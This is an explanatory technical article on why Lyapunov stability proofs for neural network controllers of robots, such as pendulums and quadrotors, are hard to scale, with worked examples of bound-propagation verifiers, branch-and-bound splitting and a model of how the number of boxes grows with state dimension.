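# Why stability proofs for neural network controllers do not yet scale to high-dimensional systems

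## What does it take to prove that a neural policy is stable?

A neural policy, also called a neural network controller, is a neural network that receives the state of a machine and returns a control action, such as a motor torque. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's parameters over many trials to collect more reward. This has worked well on a range of robots, but it does not guarantee that the machine will settle where it should. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) describes stability as the crucial guarantee that neural controllers lacked. Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on stability, published in 1892, gave control theory a way to provide that guarantee. Researchers have since applied his method to neural policies, but only for systems with a handful of variables, because of how much the proof has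 to cover.

A simple example is a pendulum that a motor at the pivot must hold upright. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. Many times a second, the policy receives the state and sets the torque, and the pendulum moves to a new state. The pendulum and policy together form the closed loop, a single dynamical system whose next state depends only on its current state. The next state is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state, π(x) is the policy's action and f is the physics. Standing upright at rest is an equilibrium of this closed loop if a pendulum that starts exactly there stays there. We measure the state as a deviation from the equilibrium, so that the equilibrium is 0.

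An equilibrium can be unstable, like that of a pencil balanced on its tip, so engineers want asymptotic stability. This means that the state stays within any chosen distance of the equilibrium if it starts close enough, and that it converges to the equilibrium over time. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges. The certified region is the part of that set for which convergence has been proved, although many papers call this part the region of attraction too.

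The size of the region of attraction depends on both the policy and the machine. For one experiment in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) limited a pendulum's motor to a third of the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. A motor that weak cannot push the pendulum straight back up from rest once it leans more than about 19 degrees from upright, the angle whose sine is one third. From there, the policy can bring it upright only by letting it fall and swinging it round.

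### From endless trajectories to a single step

Stability could be proved by solving the equations of motion, but even a simple pendulum with friction has no convenient closed-form solution. Tedrake (2024), in his MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, uses energy instead. For a pendulum without a motor, with mass m, length l, friction coefficient b, gravity g, angle θ from the hanging position and angular velocity ω, the energy is ½ml²ω² − mgl cos θ. The equations of motion show that this energy changes at the rate −bω², so it falls whenever the pendulum moves and never rises. Away from the rest positions, the velocity can be zero only for an instant, so the pendulum must end up at rest. This proof doesn't require computing a trajectory.

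For the upright pendulum the mechanical energy is no use, because standing upright is not a state of minimum energy. The proof needs some other function that plays the same part for this particular closed loop. Such a function V is called a Lyapunov function, and for a system that moves in discrete time steps the conditions on it are these:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region.
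- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for every state x in the region, where κ (kappa) is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

In continuous time, the last condition is that the rate of change of V along the system's motion must be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues first choose a region of interest, a box B of states around the equilibrium, and then pick a threshold ρ. The states where V is below ρ form a sublevel set of V, and S is the part of that set inside B. They must prove that from every state in S, V shrinks by the factor above and the next state is still in B.

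If this condition holds and the state starts anywhere in S, then after one step V is smaller, so it is still below ρ, and the state is still in the box. The state is therefore still in S, and the same argument applies to every later step. A set that the system cannot leave is called invariant. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value; with κ = 0.1, it is below one per cent of that value after 44 steps. Outside any small ball around the equilibrium, V is continuous and positive on the rest of the box, so it has a positive smallest value there. Once V drops below that value, the state must be inside the ball. This is true however small the ball is, so the state converges to the equilibrium.

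A Lyapunov function reduces a statement about infinitely long trajectories to an inequality about one time step. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, verification then doesn't require reasoning about several steps. But the inequality must hold at every state in a continuous region with as many dimensions as the system has state variables.

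The proof requires the next state to stay in the box because a system that moves in steps can jump out of it. V may be low somewhere outside the box, so a state could land there even though V decreased. The proof does not cover that state, because its conditions were checked only inside the box.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an example small enough to do by hand. The state is a point in the plane, the next state is x⁺ = x + 0.1u, and the policy is u = −x. Then x⁺ = 0.9x, so each step moves the point a tenth of the way to the origin. If V is the squared distance from the origin, then V(x⁺) = 0.81 V(x). With κ = 0.1, the condition requires V(x⁺) to be at most 0.9 V(x), which holds for every x. Suppose the box is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. A point in the square stays in it when it moves towards the origin, and V reaches its maximum of 2 at the corners,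 so any ρ above 2 makes the whole square the certified region.

Earlier work certified a smaller region. It required V to decrease over the entire box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside, here the disc of radius 1, which covers about 79 per cent of the box. Both methods understate the true region, since this system converges from anywhere in the plane. A certified region is always a lower bound on the set of states from which the policy converges. The earlier method also has a more serious problem than leaving out the corners. A large box may contain states from which the policy cannot recover, and then V cannot decrease over the whole box. For a planar quadrotor (a drone model confined to a vertical plane), Yang and colleagues could always find violations of the old condition during training. Their weaker condition requires that, at each state in the box, either V is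 at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays in the box.

In the integrator example, one line of algebra proves the inequality for all states. No such line exists when the policy is a neural network, and often V is one too. Computing V(x⁺) then means applying the policy network, the physics and the network for V in sequence, and a computer has to check the inequality.

### Why testing is not enough

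Simulating the closed loop from many starting states and checking whether it settles gives useful evidence of stability and takes little compute. It doesn't prove stability, because every simulation stops after a finite time and infinitely many starting states remain untested. Tedrake's notes contain a one-variable system, with rate of change −x + x³, that returns to 0 from every start between −1 and 1 and diverges from every start below −1 or above 1. Simulations from −0.9 to 0.9 would all settle at 0, as would one from 0.99, but one from 1.01 would diverge.

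Checking the Lyapunov inequality at sampled states is better than simulation because it removes the question of how long to simulate. But Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that a network that meets the conditions at sampled points may violate them elsewhere. Samples could support a proof if one also knew a limit on how fast the functions can change between them, called a Lipschitz constant. Shi and colleagues note that some earlier work assumed such a constant without computing it in practice.

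*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes the usual workflow. Training adjusts the policy and V to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. Then a verifier, a program that analyzes whole regions of states at a time, checks whether the conditions hold throughout the continuous region. Most current verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the inequality over a box of states and split the box where the bounds are too loose.

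A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, so its acceptance counts as a proof. It is complete if it eventually settles every claim, true or false, but this doesn't guarantee an answer in a practical amount of time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes a complete procedure that runs under a time limit and returns "unknown" when the time is up. Yarbrough and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such outcomes. They prove that the check is co-NP-complete when V is a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. One bad state is enough to refute a false claim, but no known algorithm confirms every true claim in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

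It is also easy to write code that fails to check every state in the box. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier certificate, for an aircraft model with six state variables, had skipped parts of the box. With the error corrected, the method no longer worked on that model.

A stable policy can fail the check if V is a poor choice, so a failure does not prove that the policy is unstable. Yarbrough and colleagues show a two-variable system whose trajectories all converge, together with a candidate V from a network of eight neurons. The candidate divides the plane into sixteen pieces, has a constant slope on each, and violates the conditions on ten of them. Proving that the system is stable requires a better V, and no general recipe exists for finding one.

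### From linear controllers to neural certificates

For a linear system, where the next state depends linearly on the current one, a quadratic V suffices and can be found by solving a linear matrix equation. Engineers therefore often approximate a nonlinear system by a linear one near the equilibrium and design a linear policy for that approximation, most commonly the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The guarantee then holds in the small neighbourhood where the approximation is good.

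Sum-of-squares methods can prove the Lyapunov inequality when the physics, the policy and V are all polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere, and a convex optimisation program can search for such a decomposition. Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, used this to compute regions of stability around many local LQR controllers and joined them into one nonlinear policy. However, the polynomial requirement limits the method. The two-variable system that Yarbrough and colleagues use has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, although it converges from every starting state, and a neural policy is not a polynomial.

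*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) replaced the polynomial V with a neural network. The method alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts V and the policy to reduce the Lyapunov risk, an average over sampled states of how badly the conditions fail. The falsifier then searches the whole domain, except for a tiny ball around the equilibrium, for a state at which V is not positive or does not decrease. The method adds any such state to the training samples and runs the learner again. The proof is complete when the falsifier shows that no such state exists.

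The falsifier is dReal, an SMT solver, which is a general program for deciding whether logical formulas over real numbers have a solution. dReal works to a numerical tolerance, so a state it reports as a violation may violate only a slightly altered version of the conditions. Such a false alarm adds some training but does not undermine the proof, because when dReal reports that no violating state exists, that is exactly true.

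On the inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues found a Lyapunov function V that is valid for all states within distance 6 of the equilibrium. The sum-of-squares method gave a 1.75 by 1.2 ellipse, and LQR gave a long ellipse only 0.1 wide. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report regions 300 to 600 per cent larger than with LQR. Two of the harder examples deserve less weight, because the team relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver dReal. Yang and colleagues later wrote that Chang's method worked poorly with more than two state variables, and cited reports of errors and difficulties in reproducing the results.

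V was a neural network, but the policy, initialized from the LQR solution, was "almost always linear in practice". Dai and colleagues used a neural policy and a neural V together in 2021, and Yang and colleagues later extended this to general nonlinear physics. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) still uses an SMT solver, dReal, to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height.

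### What "end to end" would mean

Chang and colleagues call their guarantee "end-to-end" because the procedure starts from a system's equations and produces a policy and a proof, with no unchecked step in between. The term is fair, but the guarantee assumes that the policy receives the exact state and that the equations are right. A stronger end-to-end certificate would cover sensing, estimation, policy and dynamics together, over all the states in which the policy is used.

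Sensing and estimation enlarge the problem. If a sensor measures only the pendulum's angle, the system must estimate the velocity, and a wrong estimate leads to a wrong torque. Yang and colleagues use a second neural network, called an observer, to correct the estimate at each step by comparing the actual sensor reading with the reading the estimate implies. The proof must then show that the estimation errors shrink to zero along with the deviation from upright. These errors add two state variables to the pendulum's original two. Even this larger problem includes uncertainty only in the starting conditions and assumes that the sensor has no noise.

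The other large assumption is about the dynamics. Shi and colleagues state that they take the dynamics as known. Dai and colleagues prove stability for a neural network that approximates the system's dynamics. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) takes the same approach, using a small network in place of a planar quadrotor. Such a proof applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

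A stability proof can allow for error in the model, but the certified region may shrink or the verifier may have more to check. If the coefficient of x³ in Tedrake's one-variable system can be anywhere from 3/4 to 3/2 instead of exactly 1, the same V still works, but the region it certifies shrinks from |x| below 1 to |x| below about 0.82. For outside disturbances such as gusts of wind, Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition that the verifier must check for every permitted disturbance as well as every state, which again adds variables.

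Stability is even harder to prove for a policy that uses a camera. The proof needs a function that gives the sensor reading for each state, and for a camera that function would have to describe everything in view. In the quadrotor example of Yang and colleagues, the lidar measures distance to flat ground along six rays, so the function is a short formula. They leave images and point clouds to future work.

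## How does a box-based verifier check the stability condition?

A stability proof requires a computer to check an inequality at every state in a region, whatever the proof assumes about sensors and physics. The Lyapunov condition requires V(x⁺) to be at most (1 − κ)V(x), so the margin, (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), must never be negative. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computes a proven lower bound on the margin over a given box of states. If the bound is zero or more, the condition holds on the whole box. If it is negative, the condition may fail somewhere in the box, or the bound may just be too loose, so the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half.

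### The condition as a graph of simple steps

Computing the margin involves the policy network, the equations of motion, and V at both the current and next states. Alpha-beta-CROWN represents the whole calculation as one computation graph, which breaks it down into elementary operations. The function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, for example, has four operations: double the input, subtract 1, apply the ReLU, and add 3. The program accepts any function built from sums, products, quotients, trigonometric functions and the usual network activations. The equations of motion therefore don't have to be polynomial, whereas sum-of-squares methods require them to be.

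In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate of change of V, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state. The verifier then adds nodes to the graph that compute the gradient by the chain rule. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the verifier in this way and found such conditions harder to prove. For each state variable, the condition contains a product of a gradient component and a velocity component, and products are hard to bound tightly with linear functions.

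### Replacing curves with straight lines

The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, so the verifier replaces each nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it. This is called a linear relaxation. The weighted sums inside a network are already linear, so they introduce no error.

For a ReLU, the lines depend on the range of its input y. Suppose y lies between p and q. If q is zero or less, the output is always 0, and if p is zero or more, the output equals the input, so in both cases the verifier uses the exact function. If the range extends on both sides of zero, the bounds are

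αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ q(y − p)/(q − p),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For inputs between −1 and 2 it is ⅔(y + 1), which gives ⅔ at y = 0, where the true output is 0. This gap is the relaxation error. Cutting the range at 0.5 reduces the gap at zero to ⅓ for the part from −1 to 0.5, and leaves no error at all for the part from 0.5 to 2.

The bounds for a product follow from a short piece of algebra. Suppose s lies between a and b, and t lies between c and d. Then s − a and t − c are both at least zero, so (s − a)(t − c) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives the first bound below, and the other end points give the rest:

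- st ≥ cs + at − ac
- st ≥ ds + bt − bd
- st ≤ cs + bt − bc
- st ≤ ds + at − ad

These bounds are called McCormick envelopes. The error of the first bound is exactly (s − a)(t − c), which is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The verifier bounds the sine in a pendulum's equation of motion with tangents and chords, chosen according to which way the curve bends over the range.

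### Working backwards to the state

The verifier combines these lines by starting at the margin and working back towards the state. At each step it has a linear bound on the margin in terms of some intermediate quantities, and it replaces each of those with a linear function of the quantities before it. The sign of the coefficient determines which line to use. If a quantity has a positive coefficient, its lower line gives a lower bound on the margin. If the coefficient is negative, the verifier must use the upper line. When only the state variables remain, the result has the form

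margin ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b for every state in the box.

The lines for a ReLU or a product depend on the range of its inputs. The verifier finds each range by applying the same procedure to the part of the graph that leads to that operation. This recursion ends at the state variables, whose ranges are the sides of the box. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient by backpropagation.

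A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. In n dimensions, the verifier finds that corner with n choices instead of checking all 2ⁿ corners. For each variable, it takes the lower end of the range if the coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. The function's value at the resulting corner is the guaranteed lower bound.

A simpler method, interval arithmetic, carries ranges forward through the graph one operation at a time, without tracking whether two quantities depend on the same state. If x lies between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −2 and 2, while the backward pass cancels the two terms and gets 0. This matters for stability because the margin is a difference between values of V at two closely related states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give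 vacuous bounds on large domains.

### An example with numbers

A system with one state variable, x⁺ = x + 0.2u, can be controlled by a policy network with two neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). This network computes −x, so x⁺ = 0.8x. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the margin is 0.9x² − 0.64x² = 0.26x², which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The verifier has to bound the computation graph one operation at a time, without making this simplification.

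Let the box be the interval from 1 to 3. One neuron receives only positive inputs there and the other only negative ones, so both relaxations are exact and only the two squares need lines. V(x) has a positive coefficient in the margin, so the verifier needs a lower bound on it. The first product formula, with both factors equal to x, gives 2x − 1. V(x⁺) has a negative coefficient and needs an upper bound. Since x⁺ lies between 0.8 and 2.4, the third formula gives 3.2x⁺ − 1.92, which is 2.56x − 1.92 in terms of x. Together these give

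margin ≥ 0.9(2x − 1) − (2.56x − 1.92) = 1.02 − 0.76x.

At the worst corner, x = 3, this is −1.26. The true margin is never below 0.26 on this box, but the bound is too loose to prove that it is positive. The verifier cuts the box at 2 and recomputes the lines for each half:

| Box | Lower line for V(x) | Upper line for V(x⁺) | Bound on the margin | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2x − 1 | 2.56x − 1.92 | 1.02 − 0.76x | −1.26 |
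| 1 to 2 | 2x − 1 | 1.92x − 1.28 | 0.38 − 0.12x | 0.14 |
| 2 to 3 | 4x − 4 | 3.2x − 3.84 | 0.24 + 0.4x | 1.04 |

Both halves now have positive bounds, so the margin is positive on the whole interval. Proving this with interval arithmetic and repeated halving would have required eleven boxes.

A better line can sometimes make a cut unnecessary. The line 2x − 1 touches the curve x² at x = 1 and falls well below it by x = 3. A line that touches the curve at x = 1.4 instead, 2.8x − 1.96, gives a margin of at least 0.156 − 0.04x, which is at least 0.036 on the whole interval, so the first attempt would have succeeded. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to an option that improves bounds in this way, by optimizing free parameters such as the slope α in the ReLU formula. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* goes further and uses Taylor expansions,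 which also account for the function's slope and curvature. Each box then takes slightly longer to check, but far fewer boxes need splitting.

### Which side to cut

The full procedure, branch-and-bound, keeps a list of boxes it still has to check. It takes a batch from the list and computes a bound for each box. It discards the boxes that pass, cuts the others in two and adds the halves to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. The boxes don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can check tens of thousands of them at once.

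Before computing any bounds, alpha-beta-CROWN searches for a state that violates the condition. It starts from many states and follows the gradient towards lower margins, moving any state that leaves the box back into it. If it finds no violation, it computes one bound over the whole box, and it cuts the box into smaller ones only if that bound fails to prove the condition. It repeats the search inside the smaller boxes, where violations can be easier to find.

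The simplest rule for cutting is to halve the longest side. The other common rule takes the linear bound that the verifier has just computed, multiplies the size of each variable's coefficient by the box's width in that variable, and cuts the variable with the largest product. Suppose a pendulum's box is 1 wide in angle and 4 wide in angular velocity, and the bound has coefficients 5 and 0.1. The first rule cuts the velocity, the longer side. The second cuts the angle, because the angle can change the bound by 5 across the box, while the velocity can change it by only 0.4. The second rule also has the advantage of not depending on the units, whereas the longest side may change if the angle is in degrees instead of radians.

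The tutorial recommends the sensitivity rule in most cases but warns that it doesn't always help. For example, suppose the margin is 4x + y² + 0.6, with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, and the verifier uses the average of the two lower lines for y². On this box the average is the constant −1, so the lower bound is 4x − 0.4, which has a minimum of −0.4 at x = 0. The coefficient of y is zero, so the sensitivity rule cuts x. The half that contains x = 0 still has a minimum of −0.4, and a verifier that followed this rule alone would go on cutting x forever. Cutting y, the longest side, raises the minimum to 0.1 on both halves and completes the proof. The sensitivity rule fails here because the coefficients measure only the slope of the bound, while all the relaxation error comes from y.

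Shi and colleagues avoid this problem when they split boxes during training. They try a cut along every variable, add up the training loss of the two halves for each cut, and keep the cut with the lowest total. This takes extra computation for every variable they try.

A verifier can also split on the neurons instead of the state. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each subproblem as a set of inputs together with a list of neurons that the verifier has fixed as on or off. A fixed ReLU is linear, so it adds no relaxation error. The bound accounts for each on/off constraint through a multiplier β, the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN. According to Shi and colleagues, this verifier usually splits on neurons, but Yang and colleagues set it to split the state for their stability proofs. Splitting the state is practical for their systems, which have at most eight variables, but the number of boxes can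 grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Boxes and curved regions

The bounds require the region to be a box, because the verifier uses the box's sides as the starting ranges and its corners to find the minimum. But the convergence proof applies to the set S, the part of the box where V is below the threshold ρ. S usually has a curved boundary, so the verifier cannot take it as its input region.

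Earlier methods avoided the difficulty by requiring V to decrease on the whole box, which proved too strict for the planar quadrotor. The box for that system extends 0.75 from the equilibrium in both position coordinates, 90 degrees in tilt, 4 in both velocities and 3 in angular velocity. At a corner, the drone is on its side, far from its target, and moving and spinning as fast as the box allows. The old condition required V to decrease even at these states, which the final certificate would not have covered. Yang and colleagues also point out that the set these methods returned was not guaranteed to be invariant, because the old condition did not check whether the next state stayed in the box.

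Written in terms of the margin, their reformulation requires this for every state x in the box B:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the margin is at least 0 and x⁺ is in B.

The states in B where V is below ρ are exactly the states in S. The first alternative therefore holds for every state in B outside S, and the second must hold for every state in S. The new statement is equivalent to the original condition on S, but it applies to a box, so the verifier can check it.

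The verifier can handle the "either … or" by computing lower bounds on both V(x) − ρ and the margin. If either bound is zero or more, that part of the condition holds on the box. The next state must also stay within two limits for each state variable. A system with n variables therefore has 2n + 1 claims, each of the form "either V(x) ≥ ρ or one particular inequality holds". The pendulum has five claims, and the quadrotor with lidar has seventeen because it has eight variables, including the estimation errors. The verifier must prove every claim on every part of the box.

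The system ẋ = −x + x³, from Tedrake's notes, shows how this works near the edge of S. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative between −1 and 1, except at the equilibrium x = 0, and positive outside that range. So the old condition fails on a box from −2 to 2. The new one holds with ρ = 0.9, because every state in the box either has V of at least 0.9 or lies between −1 and 1.

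Even with perfect bounds, the verifier must still cut some boxes near the edge. On the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, V is below 0.9 at the left end and increasing at the right end, so neither alternative holds throughout. A cut at 1 settles the right half, where V is at least 1. Another cut at 0.95 settles the left half, since V decreases from 0.9 to 0.95 and is at least 0.9025 from 0.95 to 1. This works because both alternatives hold between about 0.949 and 1. If ρ were closer to 1, this overlap would be narrower, and the verifier would need smaller boxes to place a cut inside it. Certifying the last part of a region can therefore take a lot of extra work.

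Yang and colleagues find a large threshold by bisection. They start from an estimate made during training and raise or lower it until they have one value that passes and one that fails. Then they keep testing the midpoint until the gap is small enough. Each test is a separate verification run. Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this repetition by adjusting the thresholds during a single run. When the program finds a state that violates the condition in one of the worst boxes, it changes the threshold just enough to exclude that state. Boxes that have already passed still pass, because the condition now covers fewer states.

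In that paper, time is continuous, so the state cannot jump out of the box. The verifier checks that the motion points inwards wherever the sublevel set meets a face of the box, rather than checking the next state. The paper also excludes a small sublevel set around the equilibrium, where the condition is especially hard to verify.

Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of the reformulation on its own by applying it to pendulum and path-tracking networks they had trained with an earlier method's code. The certified regions grew even though the networks were the same. The new regions could also meet the sides of the box along whole stretches, while the old ones could touch the sides only at a point.

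However, meeting the new condition doesn't guarantee a useful region. Shi and colleagues point out that training could satisfy it trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so that hardly any states lie below ρ. They therefore add a term to the training loss that encourages a large region.

### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

An SMT solver such as dReal can check the same condition, since it accepts general nonlinear formulas, including sines and smooth activations. According to Yang and colleagues, these solvers struggle as the formulas become more complex, especially when the policy, physics, sensor model, observer and V all appear together. According to the tutorial, they also make little use of graphics processors. In the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, who had extended alpha-beta-CROWN for the task, dReal needed almost eleven hours for a two-variable oscillator that alpha-beta-CROWN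 verified in four seconds, and it returned no result for a four-variable cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole).

Mixed-integer solvers are exact, but they require every function to consist of linear pieces. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, by Dai and colleagues, uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Each neuron gets a variable that is either 0 or 1, depending on which piece is active, and four linear inequalities that force the neuron's output to the correct value. The solver then maximises the violation of the Lyapunov condition over a box. If the maximum is zero, the condition holds. Otherwise the solver returns the state with the largest violation, and the paper uses that state to improve the networks.

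The model of the physics must be piecewise linear too, so Dai and colleagues trained a network to approximate the physics. Its mean squared error was around one in a million for the pendulum and the planar quadrotor, but around one in ten thousand for a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. Reducing that error would have required a network too large for the solver. When they simulated the three-dimensional quadrotor with the original equations of motion, it always reached its target, but V sometimes increased, so the inequality that held for the approximation did not always hold for the original equations.

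The number of 0-or-1 variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and in the worst case the solution time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In practice, the solver rules out many combinations without trying them, and the method can be faster than alpha-beta-CROWN on small problems. Yang and colleagues compared alpha-beta-CROWN with an earlier mixed-integer verifier on the same networks. The mixed-integer verifier was faster on a pendulum, where alpha-beta-CROWN spent most of its 11 seconds starting up, but took more than three times as long as alpha-beta-CROWN on a cart-pole.

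## Why does the number of boxes grow so fast with state dimension?

The simplest way to cover a region with small boxes is a uniform grid. With m pieces along each axis and d state variables, the grid has mᵈ boxes. Ten pieces per axis gives 100 boxes for the two variables of a pendulum, a million for the six of a planar quadrotor, and 10¹² for the twelve of a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. In the largest run that Shi and colleagues report, alpha-beta-CROWN processed about a million boxes a second. At that speed, the grid would take one second for the planar quadrotor, eleven and a half days for the three-dimensional one, and about 32 billion years for a system with 24 variables.

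Branch-and-bound cuts one side of a box at a time, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the state dimension d. Halving every side of a box takes d rounds of cuts, and each round doubles the number of boxes, so one box becomes 2ᵈ. That is 4 boxes for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and about 17 million for a system with 24. The verifier usually can't leave many sides uncut, because a wide side still contributes to the relaxation error.

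Even a grid with many boxes is coarse when the state has several dimensions. When Shi and colleagues train a policy for the planar quadrotor, they start by dividing the region of interest into a uniform grid of 46,336 boxes, which is only about six pieces per axis on average. They then split only the boxes that fail, because some parts of the region are much harder to bound than others, and a finer uniform grid would use as many boxes on the easy parts as on the hard ones.

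### Matching the box size to the margin

A better estimate must allow larger boxes where the condition is easier to prove. The following calculation is a simplified model, not a published result. It assumes that the margin at distance r from the equilibrium is cr² and that the relaxation error on a box of width h is Ch², where c and C are constants. A smooth V is usually approximately quadratic near the equilibrium, and then the margin is too. In the one-variable example of the previous section, the margin was 0.26x². The error formula matches the bounds for products, whose largest error falls to a quarter when both ranges halve.

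The verifier can settle a box if the error is no larger than the margin, which means Ch² ≤ cr². The widest box that passes therefore has

h = r√(c/C),

so boxes twice as far from the equilibrium can be twice as wide. Suppose we measure distance by the largest coordinate, so that the states within distance r form a cube of side 2r. The shell between r and 2r is then a cube of side 4r without the cube of side 2r in its middle, and its volume is (4ᵈ − 2ᵈ)rᵈ. Dividing by the volume of one box, hᵈ, gives

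number of boxes = (4ᵈ − 2ᵈ)(C/c)^(d/2).

If C = c, the boxes have width r. In the plane, the shell is then a four-by-four grid of squares with the middle four removed, leaving 12 boxes.

| State variables | Uniform grid, 10 per axis | One shell, C = c | One shell, C = 4c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 48 |
| 6 | 1 million | 4,032 | 258,048 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 17 million | 69 billion |
| 24 | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

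Doubling the number of variables roughly squares the number of boxes. At a million boxes a second and with C = c, checking one shell takes 17 seconds for 12 variables and about nine years for 24. The three-dimensional quadrotor has 12 state variables. If its policy had to estimate all of them from sensor readings, the proof would also have to cover 12 estimation errors, for a total of 24 variables.

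With C = c, each extra variable multiplies the number of boxes by about four, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only five more variables in the same time.

The distance r does not appear in the final formula, so every shell needs the same number of boxes. Doubling the width of the certified region adds one shell, as long as the two assumptions still hold that far out. Ten shells cover distances from about 0.001 to 1. Checking them would take just under three minutes for 12 variables and about ninety years for 24. Adding more shells on the inside never reaches the equilibrium itself, where the margin is zero.

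Every shell needs the same number of boxes only because the error shrinks with the square of the box width. If a verifier uses only a Lipschitz constant, its error is proportional to the width itself, say Lh. A box then passes if Lh ≤ cr², and the shell needs (4ᵈ − 2ᵈ)(L/(cr))ᵈ boxes. This count grows by a factor of 2ᵈ each time the distance r halves, so almost all the boxes are near the equilibrium.

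The same problem occurs in global optimisation, where a program searches for the lowest value of a function by cutting up its domain. The program keeps cutting near the solution before it can finish, which *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls the cluster effect. According to this survey, avoiding the effect requires an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the box width. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gives the amount of computation needed to find the lowest value to within ε. This amount generally grows as a power of 1/ε if the error is proportional to the width, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε if the error is proportional to the square of the width. The logarithm corresponds to the number of shells in the shell model.

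### How loose bounds multiply the cost

The ratio C/c measures how loose the bounds are compared with the margin, and the number of boxes grows with this ratio raised to the power d/2. If C = 4c instead of C = c, the boxes must be half as wide. One shell then takes about 19 hours instead of 17 seconds for 12 variables, and about 150 million years for 24 variables.

A small choice can change C by a factor of four. In the one-variable example, the verifier needed a straight line below the curve x². A line that touches the curve at the left end of the box gives C = 0.9, while one that touches it in the middle gives C = 0.225. The second line halves the number of boxes for one variable. The same improvement in C for a system with 12 variables would divide the number of boxes by 4,096.

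*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* arrives at the same exponent by a different route. It considers a program that always cuts the longest side and checks, to within a tolerance δ, that a function is never negative. Let K be a limit on the function's slope and H a limit on its curvature. If the starting region is a cube, the worst-case number of boxes is of the order of

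- (√d · K/δ)ᵈ times the volume of the cube, if the program uses only the limit on the slope;
- (d · H/δ)^(d/2) times the volume, if it also computes the actual slope at the centre of each box and uses the limit on the curvature.

Reducing the tolerance tenfold in a system with 12 variables multiplies the first count by 10¹² and the second by 10⁶. Better bounds halve the exponent, but the growth is still exponential. For a cube of volume 1 with H = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second formula gives 200 boxes for two variables, 216 million for six and 3 × 10¹⁸ for twelve. These worst-case counts assume that the program never stops early.

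The time per box also grows with the number of variables, d, but much more slowly than the number of boxes does. In the same paper, it grows in proportion to d if the program computes only slopes, and to d² if it also computes curvatures. Going from 12 variables to 24 therefore makes each box take at most about four times as long, while the number of boxes grows by a factor of millions.

### What the shell model leaves out

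In the model, every box in a shell has the same width, set by the smallest margin at that distance. A real verifier splits boxes adaptively, making them narrow only where the margin requires it, so it may need far fewer boxes than the model predicts.

The model also treats all variables alike, although some may hardly affect the bound. The sensitivity rule in the tutorial by Li and colleagues seldom cuts such variables. A 12-variable system in which only six need cutting could therefore need about as many boxes as a six-variable system, thousands per shell instead of millions.

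However, C may grow with the number of variables, because a larger system has more nonlinear operations and their errors add up. Suppose a system consists of 12 independent copies of the one-variable example, and V is the sum of the 12 squares. The smallest margin at distance r is still 0.26r², since 11 of the variables can be zero. But even with the better line, the error on a box is 12 times 0.225h², or 2.7h². The ratio C/c is about 10, so one shell takes about eight months instead of 17 seconds. The factor d in the second formula above reflects a similar effect.

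This system is still easy to certify. The copies don't affect one another, so one can prove the condition for each variable separately, with a handful of boxes per shell. The exponential growth here comes from covering all 12 dimensions at once. Complexity theory addresses the harder question of whether a better method could always avoid such growth.

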